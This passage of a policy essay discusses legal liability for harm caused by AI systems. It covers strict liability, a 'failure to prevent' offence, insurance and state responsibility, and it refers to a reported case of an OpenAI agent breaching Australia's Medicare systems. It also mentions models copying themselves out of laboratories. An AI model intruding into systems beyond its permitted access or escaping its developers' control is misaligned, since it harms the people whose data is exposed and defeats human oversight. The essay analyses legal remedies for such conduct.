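Criminal law did not fill the gap in Australia. The federal police did not investigate OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics, and Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether the company had broken the law. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, urged governments to consider enforcing existing laws against computer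 intrusion. Using these laws is quicker than passing a new statute, but they usually require intent, and OpenAI says it did not intend what happened.

### Proposals for new liability rules

The Australian review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. British and Australian bribery laws already work in a similar way. Under the proposed offence, prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone at the company wanted the break-in. The offence's weakness is that prosecutors and companies would have to agree on which steps are reasonable against behaviour nobody has seen before. Reasonable steps would be clearer for an escape by a known route, such as an open internet connection, than for a new one.

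*Strict liability* would remove that argument. The American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. He would also add punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something much worse, because a company could never pay for a catastrophe. The developer knows most about the model and can do most to contain it, but under a negligence rule it has no reason to take precautions that courts do not yet require.

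Opponents reply that strict liability would discourage useful models along with dangerous ones, and that developers would have to pay for harm caused by customers' recklessness and victims' bad security. The second objection is weaker when a model copies itself out of a laboratory than when a customer has equipped it with hacking tools. A strict liability rule limited to escapes might therefore attract support from people who oppose strict liability for AI in general.

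In 2020 the European Parliament called for a rule between these positions. Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable up to fixed limits, 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for certain other losses, and would have to carry insurance. Parliament's definition of an operator also depended on control over the risk, and it included companies that continuously supply an AI system's data and support. The Commission's 2022 proposal did not include strict liability for operators.

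Compulsory insurance would help victims when the defendant is a small firm, and insurers could require secure weights before selling a policy. But as with modified organisms, insurers have almost no record of accidents on which to base prices. The losses may also occur together, since a thousand copies of one model can exploit the same flaw on the same night. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have had standard wording that lets them exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. A state fund or a pool of developers could carry the risk instead. The leading developers are few enough for a pool to work, though they may not want to open their laboratories to competitors.

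The remaining option is to make states pay. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a country that launches a satellite is liable for the damage it does on the ground, even if the country was not at fault. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars from the Soviet government and settled for 3 million. A similar rule for AI would let Kenya deal with the US government, and would give the United States a strong reason to supervise its laboratories. But the rule would be harder to apply to AI, because a copy of an altered public model may have no identifiable country of origin, whereas a rocket launch is easy to trace. The governments that host the largest developers would also have the most to lose by signing.

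Without such a treaty, a state is responsible only for its own breaches of international law. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, over mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not *knowingly* allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. Governments disagree about how far this rule binds them in cyberspace. Even if the rule is read broadly, Australia would have to show that the United States knew or should have known what OpenAI's agent was doing in June, and OpenAI did not find out until August.
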